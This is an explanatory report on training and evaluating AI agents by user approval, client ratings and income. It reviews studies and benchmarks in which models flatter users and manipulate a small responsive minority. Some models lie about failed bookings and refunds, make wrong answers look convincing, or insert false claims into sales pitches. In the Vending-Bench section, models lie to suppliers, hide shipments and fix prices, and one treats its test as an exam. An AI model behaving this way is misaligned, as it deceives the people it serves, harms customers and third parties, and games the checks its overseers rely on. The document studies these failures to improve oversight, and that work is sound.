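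This method is less likely to teach the model to avoid hard tasks, because a failed suggestion leads to a corrected example instead of a penalty. A correction also contains more information than a rating, since it shows what the model should have written. But Dong and colleagues treat the final code as correct, when it is only what the developer accepted. If the developer doesn't notice a fault in the model's code, the system saves that faulty code as the answer for the model to learn from.

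A developer of freelance agents could similarly ask clients for the version they ended up using. For the server job, this might be the commands that finally got the graphics card working. The developer would have to wait until the client had used the server for real work, because a client asked earlier might send back the agent's broken installation unchanged.

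## Chat models trained on user approval

Cursor's users could run the agent's code, but people who ask a chatbot for advice often have only the answer itself to judge, so their approval depends a good deal on how it sounds. Chatbot makers have trained models on this approval, and the results show how an agent can please people without helping them.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it should have been candid. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

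OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

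Changing the weights of the reward signals can make a model favor flattery even if every signal stays the same. In an invented example, a flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than a candid one on the primary signal and 0.3 higher on thumbs ratings. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and thumbs ratings have the rest, the candid answer scores 0.10 higher overall (0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.3). If the weights are equal, the flattering answer scores 0.05 higher. OpenAI hasn't published a comparison with the thumbs signal removed, so how much that signal contributed to the flattery is unknown.

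Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests, which don't involve users, generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. OpenAI released the new version because of the response from users in the A/B test, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

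Like Cursor's A/B tests, OpenAI's test was weak evidence because it measured something close to what training had rewarded. OpenAI's A/B tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between answers, and usage. Trial users would probably have liked the new version whether or not its advice was better.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

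In its fuller account, published on May 2, OpenAI announced changes to its release procedure. It would add tests for sycophancy, try some updates on volunteers first, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It would also block a release over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if the A/B results looked good. A developer of freelance agents could adopt the same rule, so that a few experts' doubts can outweigh many satisfied clients.

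### Meta's love reactions

Meta ran a more controlled experiment, in which three versions of a model differed only in how much users' approval counted in training. Users of its chatbot could add a heart, called a love reaction, to any message, and about one message in 1,000 received one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose this signal partly because new users who gave more hearts were more likely to be active the following week.

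They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which answers would get a love reaction (a heart). They then tested it on ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had not directly optimized for love reactions. The reward model's average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in love reactions that Meta had measured in A/B tests. But the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones.

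Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model. In all three, they weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, and scored each quality with its own reward model.

| Result | No weight on love | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love reactions from real users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
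| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a margin of error from about 1% to 19%. The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

The models said "bye" more often because users often left a heart as they finished a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the highest weight learned to end conversations for no reason, and sometimes said goodbye after every message when the user typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Freelance clients give their ratings at the end of a job, so an agent trained on those ratings might likewise learn to declare the work finished too early.

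The other rewards limited the harm from the love reward. The love reward model tended to penalize proper refusals, because users rarely give a heart to an answer that refuses their request. Removing such examples from its training data hardly helped, so Meta relied on the safety reward instead. The share of unsafe answers rose by just over one percentage point, and tripling the weight on the love reward didn't raise it further.

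Helpfulness suffered more. Han and colleagues describe the drop as 16%, but this kind of score has no natural zero, so the percentage means little. On the usual scale for such reward models, a gap of 0.25 between two answers means that evaluators would prefer the higher-scoring one about 56% of the time, which is a real but limited loss. Meta didn't train a version on hearts alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse the model would have become without the other rewards.

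For future work, Han and colleagues suggest rewarding the model for hearts only when an answer is already helpful. A developer could similarly count client ratings only for work that passes an independent check. Simply adding the rating to the check's score instead would let an agent make up for a broken installation by charming the client.

### Manipulating the few who reward it

A model that can tell users apart can treat each one differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama 3 model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The conversations involved therapy-style talks, travel booking, advice on risky choices, and political questions. The model had already gone through safety training and at first behaved well in almost all of the conversations.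 Within a few rounds of training on the ratings, it was encouraging some users' drug use and agreeing with extreme political views.

The booking task is the most similar to freelance work. The model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad feedback when the model admitted the error, so it learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk them out of the trip instead, or carried on as if it had never tried to book. The agent in the server example that hides an error message is also rewarded for concealing a failure.

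Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users responsive to manipulation and put hints about each user's character in the conversation. Even when only 2% of users were responsive, the model learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful behavior, but gave everyone else appropriate advice.

Training on user approval can teach a model to encourage harmful behavior even if very few users reward it. If honest advice earns an average reward of 0.5 from everyone, while harmful encouragement earns 1 from the responsive 2% and 0 from the rest, then encouraging everyone would earn only 0.02 on average, and training would discourage it. But encouraging only the responsive users and giving the rest honest advice would earn 0.98 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.51, slightly more than the 0.5 from giving everyone honest advice. A developer who watched only the average would miss such a small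 change.

Two attempts to prevent this worked poorly:

- **Adding safety training.** Williams and colleagues mixed in standard safety examples, up to 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behavior in therapy conversations, but it improved the model's results on standard safety tests, which made the problem harder to detect.
- **Filtering the training data.** A second model removed conversations that it judged harmful. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best everywhere. In the booking task it stopped the lies about successful bookings, and the model learned to steer users away from booking instead.

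The study's main weakness is that its users were simulated. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that one of their four situations, the advice on risky choices, is unrealistic. They got similar results with other models of up to 27 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The experiment shows that a model can learn through training to find and exploit a responsive minority, but it doesn't measure how large that minority is among real users or clients.

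Later data from real users suggest that harmful conversations can earn approval outside a simulation. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for cases that risked giving users false beliefs, replacing their moral judgments, or leading them to act against their values. Severe cases of the most common kind, false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But among conversations that users rated, those with a moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

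This doesn't prove that the risky behavior caused the approval, since these conversations differed from others in many ways, including how personal they were. Timing may partly explain the approval. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and soon regretted it, and a thumbs-up given when the draft appeared would not reflect that regret. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, and found that it didn't reliably discourage the risky ones, so developers can't assume that adding a general-purpose reward model will correct the faults in users' ratings.

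### Making wrong answers convincing

The simulated users rewarded lies that they had no way to check. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested real people who had limited time to check the answers. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In a programming task, it wrote a program to solve a problem. They trained the models on rewards designed to imitate human approval, then asked people to judge answers from before and after training without knowing which were which.

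For the reading task, 35 evaluators hired on Upwork had the passage and three minutes per question. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading; general preferences of chatbot users | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
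| Reading; judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming; the two easiest tests for each problem | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases while the share of correct answers barely changed. In the reading task, the trained models invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. In the programming task, wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so the higher approval didn't come from less effort.

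More evaluators wouldn't necessarily have solved the problem. In the programming task, their verdicts correlated more strongly with one another (0.63) than with whether the program was correct (0.49). They seem to have missed many of the same faults, and averaging their verdicts can't correct a mistake that most of them share.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading programs from the model's internal activity. The method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but here it did little better than chance. Training on actual correctness produced more correct answers, and the wrong ones misled people far less often. But that remedy requires someone to know the right answers, and a developer who relies on client ratings doesn't have them.

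A later review of the code casts doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary training. Fluri, Chandna and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training software had cut the reading passages so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models never saw the passage. In the programming task, the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. The three researchers criticize this experiment but accept that training on user feedback can encourage manipulation, and Carroll also worked on the study with simulated users.

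Fluri and colleagues repeated one of the two reading experiments with a newer model, full passages and step-by-step reasoning, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. When they reran the original setup, accuracy fell as the reward rose. When they kept the other changes but shortened the passages again, accuracy hardly improved, but it didn't fall. The original result therefore seems to depend on details of the setup beyond the missing text. They didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators or rerun the programming experiment.

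The review doesn't change the finding that the original evaluators approved more wrong answers after training. But the experiment is now weak evidence that training on human approval normally has this effect. It is better evidence of what happens when the model can't find the right answer and the reward doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Some freelance jobs are like this, such as the server job when the agent can't install the drivers and the client doesn't know how to test them.

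### Do people rate flattery higher?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. Participants read or discussed advice about personal conflicts, and the AI either endorsed or disapproved of the user's behavior. Participants rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were more willing to use the endorsing AI again, although its replies left them less willing to apologize or repair the relationship.

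One of these experiments also gives evidence on whether people rate AI agents as generously as they rate humans. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. An AI wrote it in both cases, but participants who believed a person had written it rated its quality 0.64 points higher on a seven-point scale. The experiment concerned advice rather than paid work, but it suggests that an agent may get lower ratings than a freelancer for the same result.

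The experiments had no neutral reply, so people may have disliked criticism more than they liked praise. Naveed and Fain (2026) provide some support for this in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They used different instructions to make one objective and two flattering versions of GPT-5.4-mini, and compared these with the ordinary model. About 400 people either discussed policy questions with one version or used its feedback to improve emails they had written.

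In a separate test, a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer. The objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6%, and the most flattering one 8.7%. Yet people found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than all the others. They rated the flattering versions no better than the ordinary model, which already agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one benchmark. Each study had only about 50 people per version, so the studies could have missed a small benefit from extra flattery.

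In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people usually found supportive but balanced replies the warmest, and found replies less warm when the flattery became obvious. Training on ratings may therefore not produce absurd praise. But an agent that never raises an unwelcome problem could still get good ratings, and its omissions would be harder to notice than obvious flattery.

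The emails allow a small comparison between user approval and the quality of finished work. Naveed and Fain had an AI grader score the emails without knowing which version had helped with each, and found no significant difference between versions. A developer who chose between these versions by user satisfaction would have rejected the most accurate one without getting better emails.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that labels changed what people thought of a flattering chatbot but not how much it swayed them, so warning people about flattery may not be enough to protect them.

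### Would a paying client be harder to fool?

A freelance client's approval should be more reliable than a chat user's because the client has money at stake, a written brief to compare the work with, and sometimes knowledge of the field. None of these experiments varied any of these three factors to measure its effect.

Wen and colleagues come closest, because their evaluators had something like all three. In the reading task, evaluators earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. In the programming task, a confident verdict paid $9 if it was right and $1 if it was wrong. Evaluators had relevant experience and could check answers against the passage or problem description. They still approved roughly half to two-thirds of the trained model's wrong answers. Modest stakes and a reference text therefore don't guarantee good judgment, but the study had no comparison group, so it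 can't show how much they helped.

Larger sums should lead to more careful checking, up to a point. Suppose a client would lose $200 if the work had a hidden fault, there is a 10% chance of one, and a check would find it half the time. The check is worth 0.1 × 0.5 × $200 = $10, or ten minutes of the client's time at $60 an hour. That is no more time than the programming evaluators had. With $5,000 at stake, the same check would be worth more than four hours. As agents improve and faults become rarer, a check is worth less. If the chance of a fault fell to 2%, the client with $200 at stake should spend only two minutes on it.

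A brief helps the client notice missing work, such as a translation that covers half the document, but not mistakes in the brief itself. Suppose the firm in the server example asks for a driver version that doesn't work with its machine-learning software. A candid agent would object and might annoy the client. A sycophantic agent would praise the plan and install the requested version, and the client could compare the result with the brief and find nothing wrong.

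An evaluator's expertise should help most with faults that are hard to see. The GPT-4o episode hints at this, since some expert testers sensed a problem while trial users were content, though the experts also had a different job. But many clients hire a freelancer because they lack the skill to do the work themselves. Wen and colleagues didn't compare evaluators of different ability, so their results don't show how much expertise would help.

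These advantages should also protect acceptance more than they protect star ratings, which clients give after paying. On the platform that Filippas and colleagues studied, ratings also covered communication and cooperation, and a pleasant manner could raise those two scores directly. Some of that increase would be deserved, because clients value good communication, but a developer couldn't easily separate the deserved part from the effect of flattery.

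In one respect, a client may be easier to manipulate than a paid evaluator. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the evaluators who will score it, so it can learn only tricks that work on people in general. Over a long job, however, a client reveals how much they know, how closely they read and how they react to bad news. An agent could use this information to choose which faults to mention, just as it could use a client's job post to guess how lenient they will be.

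A developer could measure how well clients resist persuasion by giving them finished work with known faults to judge. The developer would recruit both experts and novices, and vary whether they have their own money at stake or receive a flat fee, and whether the brief is detailed or short. If clients with their own money at stake approved 38% of the faulty work and those on a flat fee approved 48%, reliably detecting the difference would take about 380 faulty jobs in each group. The faulty work should come from an agent already trained on client approval, since an untrained agent's mistakes may be much easier to spot.

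## Agents told to earn as much as they can

A developer could judge an agent by how much money it earns instead of asking clients what they thought of the work. Income adds up over many customers, and an agent that does bad work should eventually lose business. But an agent can also earn more by underbidding, misleading customers or fixing prices with its competitors.

In most experiments, researchers tell an already trained model to make money and leave its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) unchanged. These experiments show which tactics a model will try when money is the goal. For *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) instead trained models on simulated buyers' choices, which tests more directly what behavior a sales reward reinforces.

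### Bidding for simulated jobs

In *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026) built a simulated freelance market and prompted language models to compete in it. In each round, an agent either bids on jobs or practices a skill. Practice raises a skill number in the simulation but doesn't change the model's weights. The simulation scores each finished job and uses that score to update the agent's reputation, so clients can't inflate ratings. In the main experiments, the agent is paid the price it bid, whatever the quality of its work.

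The simulated clients rank bids by

score = reputation^0.6 × (budget / bid)^0.4

with some random noise added. Suppose the server job has a budget of $200, and an agent with a reputation of 0.8 out of 1 bids the full amount. Without the noise, an agent with a reputation of 0.6 can win by bidding less than about $130.

Eight language models and two simple rules competed for 100 rounds. These four results show how loosely earnings followed reputation:

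| Agent | Earnings | Average winning bid, as a share of the budget | Average reputation (out of 5) | Rounds spent practicing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | $727 | 55% | 3.34 | 2.9% |
| GPT-5 | $703 | 74% | 2.80 | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $494 | 73% | 3.36 | 13.0% |
| Simple rule: bid on the biggest budgets | $284 | 80% | 3.33 | 11.1% |

GPT-OSS-120B earned the most by underbidding. GPT-5 earned the second most, with the second-lowest reputation of the ten models. The correlation between reputation and earnings across all ten was only about 0.19, so even an honest reputation score was a weak predictor of which model would earn the most in this market. Newer models may bid differently.

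Chiu and colleagues then prompted some GPT-5 agents to assess their own chances, study their rivals and plan ahead. These agents earned an average of $634, compared with $419 for agents told to reason step by step, but their average reputation was slightly lower (2.83 compared with 2.97). A developer who looked only at income would see a 51% improvement, although the clients were getting no better work.

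The market's rules also affected prices. When agents could see the previous round's winning bids, they undercut one another, and winning bids late in the simulation averaged 61% of the budget instead of 71%. Paying agents in proportion to quality raised the average benefit to clients from 0.31 to 0.66 on the simulation's scale. That is a good argument for performance pay, but the simulated payments were based on each job's true quality, which a real client doesn't know.

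A separate test measured concentration among 100 agents that made their choices at random. Because software can do many jobs at once, the agents with the best reputations could take a disproportionate share. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every agent gets the same amount and approaches 1 when one agent gets everything, was 0.70 with one kind of job and 0.24 with 64 kinds. Since the agents chose at random, the concentration came from the market's rules, not from strategy. A top agent's income could therefore exaggerate a small advantage in quality.

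The agents in this market couldn't negotiate with clients, manipulate feedback or agree on prices with rivals. This left them few ways to be dishonest, so the falling prices don't show what agents would do if they could talk to one another.

### When agents judge and pay for the work

In *Diagon*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) had AI agents act as both clients and workers. Their market has 25 agents built on five models. The agents post tasks, submit sealed bids, do one another's tasks and decide how much to pay. The tasks come from benchmarks with known answers, but the client doesn't see the true score. The client must pay at least half of the winning bid and can keep the rest.

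Trade made the agents better off overall. The value of each completed task, minus computing costs, was 1.58 times as high as when agents did their own tasks. But payment was a poor measure of quality. Clients could recognize excellent work and obvious failures, but for work that scored above 0 but below 0.5, the correlation between quality and payment was only 0.16, so quality accounted for less than 3% of the variation in payment. Clients also underpaid for 14% of adequate work (work that scored at least 0.5).

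Some of this underpayment may have been misjudgment and some stinginess, since the client keeps whatever it doesn't pay. But stinginess didn't seem to make agents richer. Agents with a record of paying in full tended to end up with more money (a correlation of 0.44), though richer agents may also have found it easier to pay in full.

Payments like these give a worker little reason to improve mediocre work. In Diagon, the worker chooses which model to use and pays for it. Suppose a better model costs an extra dollar and raises the score from 0.2 to 0.4. If the payment rises by less than a dollar, the worker earns more by using the cheaper model.

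Every six rounds, the simulation removed the poorest agent and copied the richest. This selects for income without changing any model's weights. When Liu and colleagues instead removed three agents every three rounds, work quality and agents' wealth both fell. Faster turnover also gave agents less time to build relationships, so selection for wealth may not be the main cause.

Liu and colleagues also tried showing agents which model family their trading partners belonged to. Trade between different families fell sharply, and quality did not improve. In such a market, an agent's income would depend partly on how many potential clients came from its own model family.

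### Training on what sells

El and Zou trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, to write sales pitches for electronics from Amazon. Each model wrote two pitches for the same product, and 20 simulated customers, each played by GPT-4o mini with a different personality, chose the one they preferred. Training then made the model more likely to write the pitch that the majority chose. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments.

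El and Zou compared each trained model with its original version in head-to-head contests and had GPT-4o check the pitches for misrepresentation. A trained model only as good as the original would win 50% of the contests.

| Model and training | Contests won, above 50% | Pitches with misrepresentation before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, choices only | +6.3 points | 2.28% | 2.41% |
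| Llama, choices and comments | +5.9 points | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, choices only | +0.1 points | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, choices and comments | +0.5 points | 0.91% | 1.27% |

*Moloch's Bargain* reports in its abstract that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The sales figure is the amount by which the share of contests won exceeded 50%. The deception figure is the relative increase in misleading pitches from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more per thousand. Qwen's misrepresentation rose more than Llama's even though its pitches hardly sold better.

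The rise in misrepresentation could also be due to chance. If GPT-4o checked one pitch for each of the 1,024 test products, random variation could easily produce any one of the four increases. All four changes are in the same direction, which is weak evidence of a real effect. El and Zou repeated the checks three times with similar results, so the grader was consistent, but another training run might still produce a different result.

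The evidence is stronger for social media, where the simulated audience rewarded engaging posts about news stories. Training on the audience's choices and comments raised Qwen's rate of disinformation from 1.66% to 4.79%, an increase that is hard to attribute to chance. But it lowered Llama's rate from 7.78% to 5.53%, so the same kind of reward can have opposite side effects on different models.

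False claims can't explain most of Llama's better sales either. Even if every misleading pitch from the version trained on comments had won its contest, those pitches would account for only 1.3 points of the 5.9-point gain. Unless the grader missed many false claims, the rest must have come from other changes in the writing. But the reward did nothing to discourage false claims, because the simulated customers saw only the pitches and couldn't tell which claims were false. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material.

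El and Zou also tested Llama's pitches on people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. This is good evidence that simulated customers can predict which pitch people will like. But these people didn't receive a product either. A real customer who ordered a silicone case and got a plastic one could return it or complain. Training on real sales would therefore penalize some false claims, if the customer noticed and the developer waited for returns before giving the reward.

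### A year of running a vending machine

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated and real businesses, has models run a simulated vending machine. Early models had trouble staying on task. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) reported that every model had runs in which it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in irrelevant loops. More recent models make steady profits, and some do so dishonestly.

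In the current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model's score is its bank balance after a simulated year. The model starts with $500, finds suppliers, negotiates prices and deals with customers. In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. In one arena test, a prompt quoted in the profile *Andon Labs* threatened less profitable agents with shutdown.

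Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compares three models released around September with earlier ones. The arena balances are averages over four games among the three new models.

| Model | Balance when alone | Balance in the arena | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | – | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | Lied to suppliers; kept goods it hadn't paid for |
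| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | – | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; hid duplicate shipments; refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | Lied to suppliers; refused refunds; rejected collusion about 30 times |

Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This rule is sensible but probably undercounts lies.

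The lies could be profitable. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda and told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00. The new supplier matched the false price, cutting the cost by 26%. Training Opus 5.5 on its bank balance would have reinforced this kind of tactic, though nobody was doing so.

An agent can earn more by refusing refunds, since every refund lowers its final balance. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 told a customer it had processed a refund when it hadn't. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, made up supplier bids, and broke agreements with rivals.

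AI agents have agreed on prices with their rivals in business simulations. In an arena game described by TechCrunch, as quoted by Reece (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and its competitors were all buying drinks for $1.50. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. Once the others had agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14 to take their customers. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in nine of 12 runs of the lab's other business simulations.

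When sellers in a cartel keep their prices high, customers pay more for the same drink, and the higher income looks like better management. Agents bidding for the server job could do the same by agreeing never to bid below $180. The client would see several similar bids and might assume $180 is the market price.

It is unclear how much of the models' income came from misconduct. GPT-6 Astra earned the most and did not lie, so high earnings don't require lying. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* describes a model that behaved better than its predecessors and earned less, but that model also used about five times as many reasoning tokens and had to compress its memory more often. Opus 5.5 gave up collusion and earned less than Opus 5, but it also earned less when each ran alone, with no rivals to collude with. A better test would run the same model with and without a filter that blocked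 false quotes, and compare the balances.

Results can also change when a model suspects it is being tested. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th after treating a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It remembered details from the benchmark's paper, placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and bargained weakly. Its balance is therefore weaker evidence of how it would run a business it believed was real. Other models may lie more readily because they think the supplier is fictional.

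### Agent job boards and real customers

In early 2026, several websites began offering paid work to AI agents. Chiu and colleagues describe ClawGig and Dotblack, which list open jobs and agents' services, and ClawTasks, Clawlancer and WORQ, which use various combinations of bounties, proposals, escrow and delegation between agents. These sites broadly resemble Upwork, but new agents can join cheaply, the sites do little to verify them, and their reputation systems are basic. An agent with a bad record could presumably return under a new name, and fake reviews would be easier to get than on an established platform.

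Chiu and colleagues don't report how much clients have paid through these sites, and a list of open jobs doesn't show that anyone is earning money from them. Andon Labs has published sales figures from a different kind of test, in which agents ran real businesses. In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), three models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, a bank account, a browser and email. The rules barred unsolicited messages and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours.

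All 15 businesses lost money. Adding up the figures on Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* gives these results:

| Model | Total sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first without selling anything, largely because it spent little. An agent that did nothing would have beaten all three. Three days is too short to judge a new business, which usually has to spend money before it earns any. A developer who trained agents on profits over such a short period would teach them to avoid spending, just as Composer learned from Cursor's rewards to avoid risky edits.

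An agent's balance in a simulation may also be a poor guide to how well it can earn money from real customers. GPT-6 Astra turned $500 into more than $15,000 in the vending simulation, but its successor made no sales to real customers in 77 hours. The two tests differ in length and in many other ways, but the vending machine came with a location and a supply of customers, while the real businesses had to find their own.

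### What the bank balance leaves out

A bank balance includes money received by a certain date but does not subtract money owed. Suppose an agent does ten $200 jobs in November, and the developer scores it by its balance at the end of the month. Its score is $2,000. If three clients find serious faults in December and get refunds, the agent has earned only $1,400. An agent that hides faults until December will score better than one that admits them and refunds the clients in November.

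Businesses deal with this by recording debts when they arise. A developer could do the same by deducting every refund an agent owes, whether or not it has paid, and the cost of any goods it has kept without paying. This would remove much of the gain from refusing refunds or hiding duplicate shipments. But someone other than the agent would have to keep the accounts, since Grok 4.7 wrote hiding shipments into its own notes as a policy.

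Faults that clients never find, such as the failed installation in the server example, don't lead to refunds. The developer could pay an expert to inspect some finished jobs. If the agent saves $50 by skipping the final test and the expert inspects one job in ten, the penalty for a skipped test would have to exceed $500 to make skipping unprofitable, even if the expert caught every skipped test in the inspected jobs.

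Even a perfect account of what clients received would omit harm to other people. Suppose a shop hires an agent to write product descriptions, and the agent makes up the claim about the silicone watch case. Sales rise and the shop pays a bonus. The shop may be satisfied even if it knows the claim is false, because the harm falls on its customers. More accurate client ratings wouldn't reveal the problem, since the work was valuable to the client.

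The developer would therefore need separate checks for false claims, price-fixing and other harm to third parties. A small sample would miss gradual changes. To reliably detect a rise in misleading pitches from 2.28% to 2.60%, the developer would have to check about 36,000 pitches from each version of the agent. A fixed fine may not be enough to deter violations. If a price agreement brings in an extra $500 and the fine is $100, the agent still gains $400 by joining. It would be safer to give no reward for income from a job or sale that failed the check, and to penalize the violation as well.
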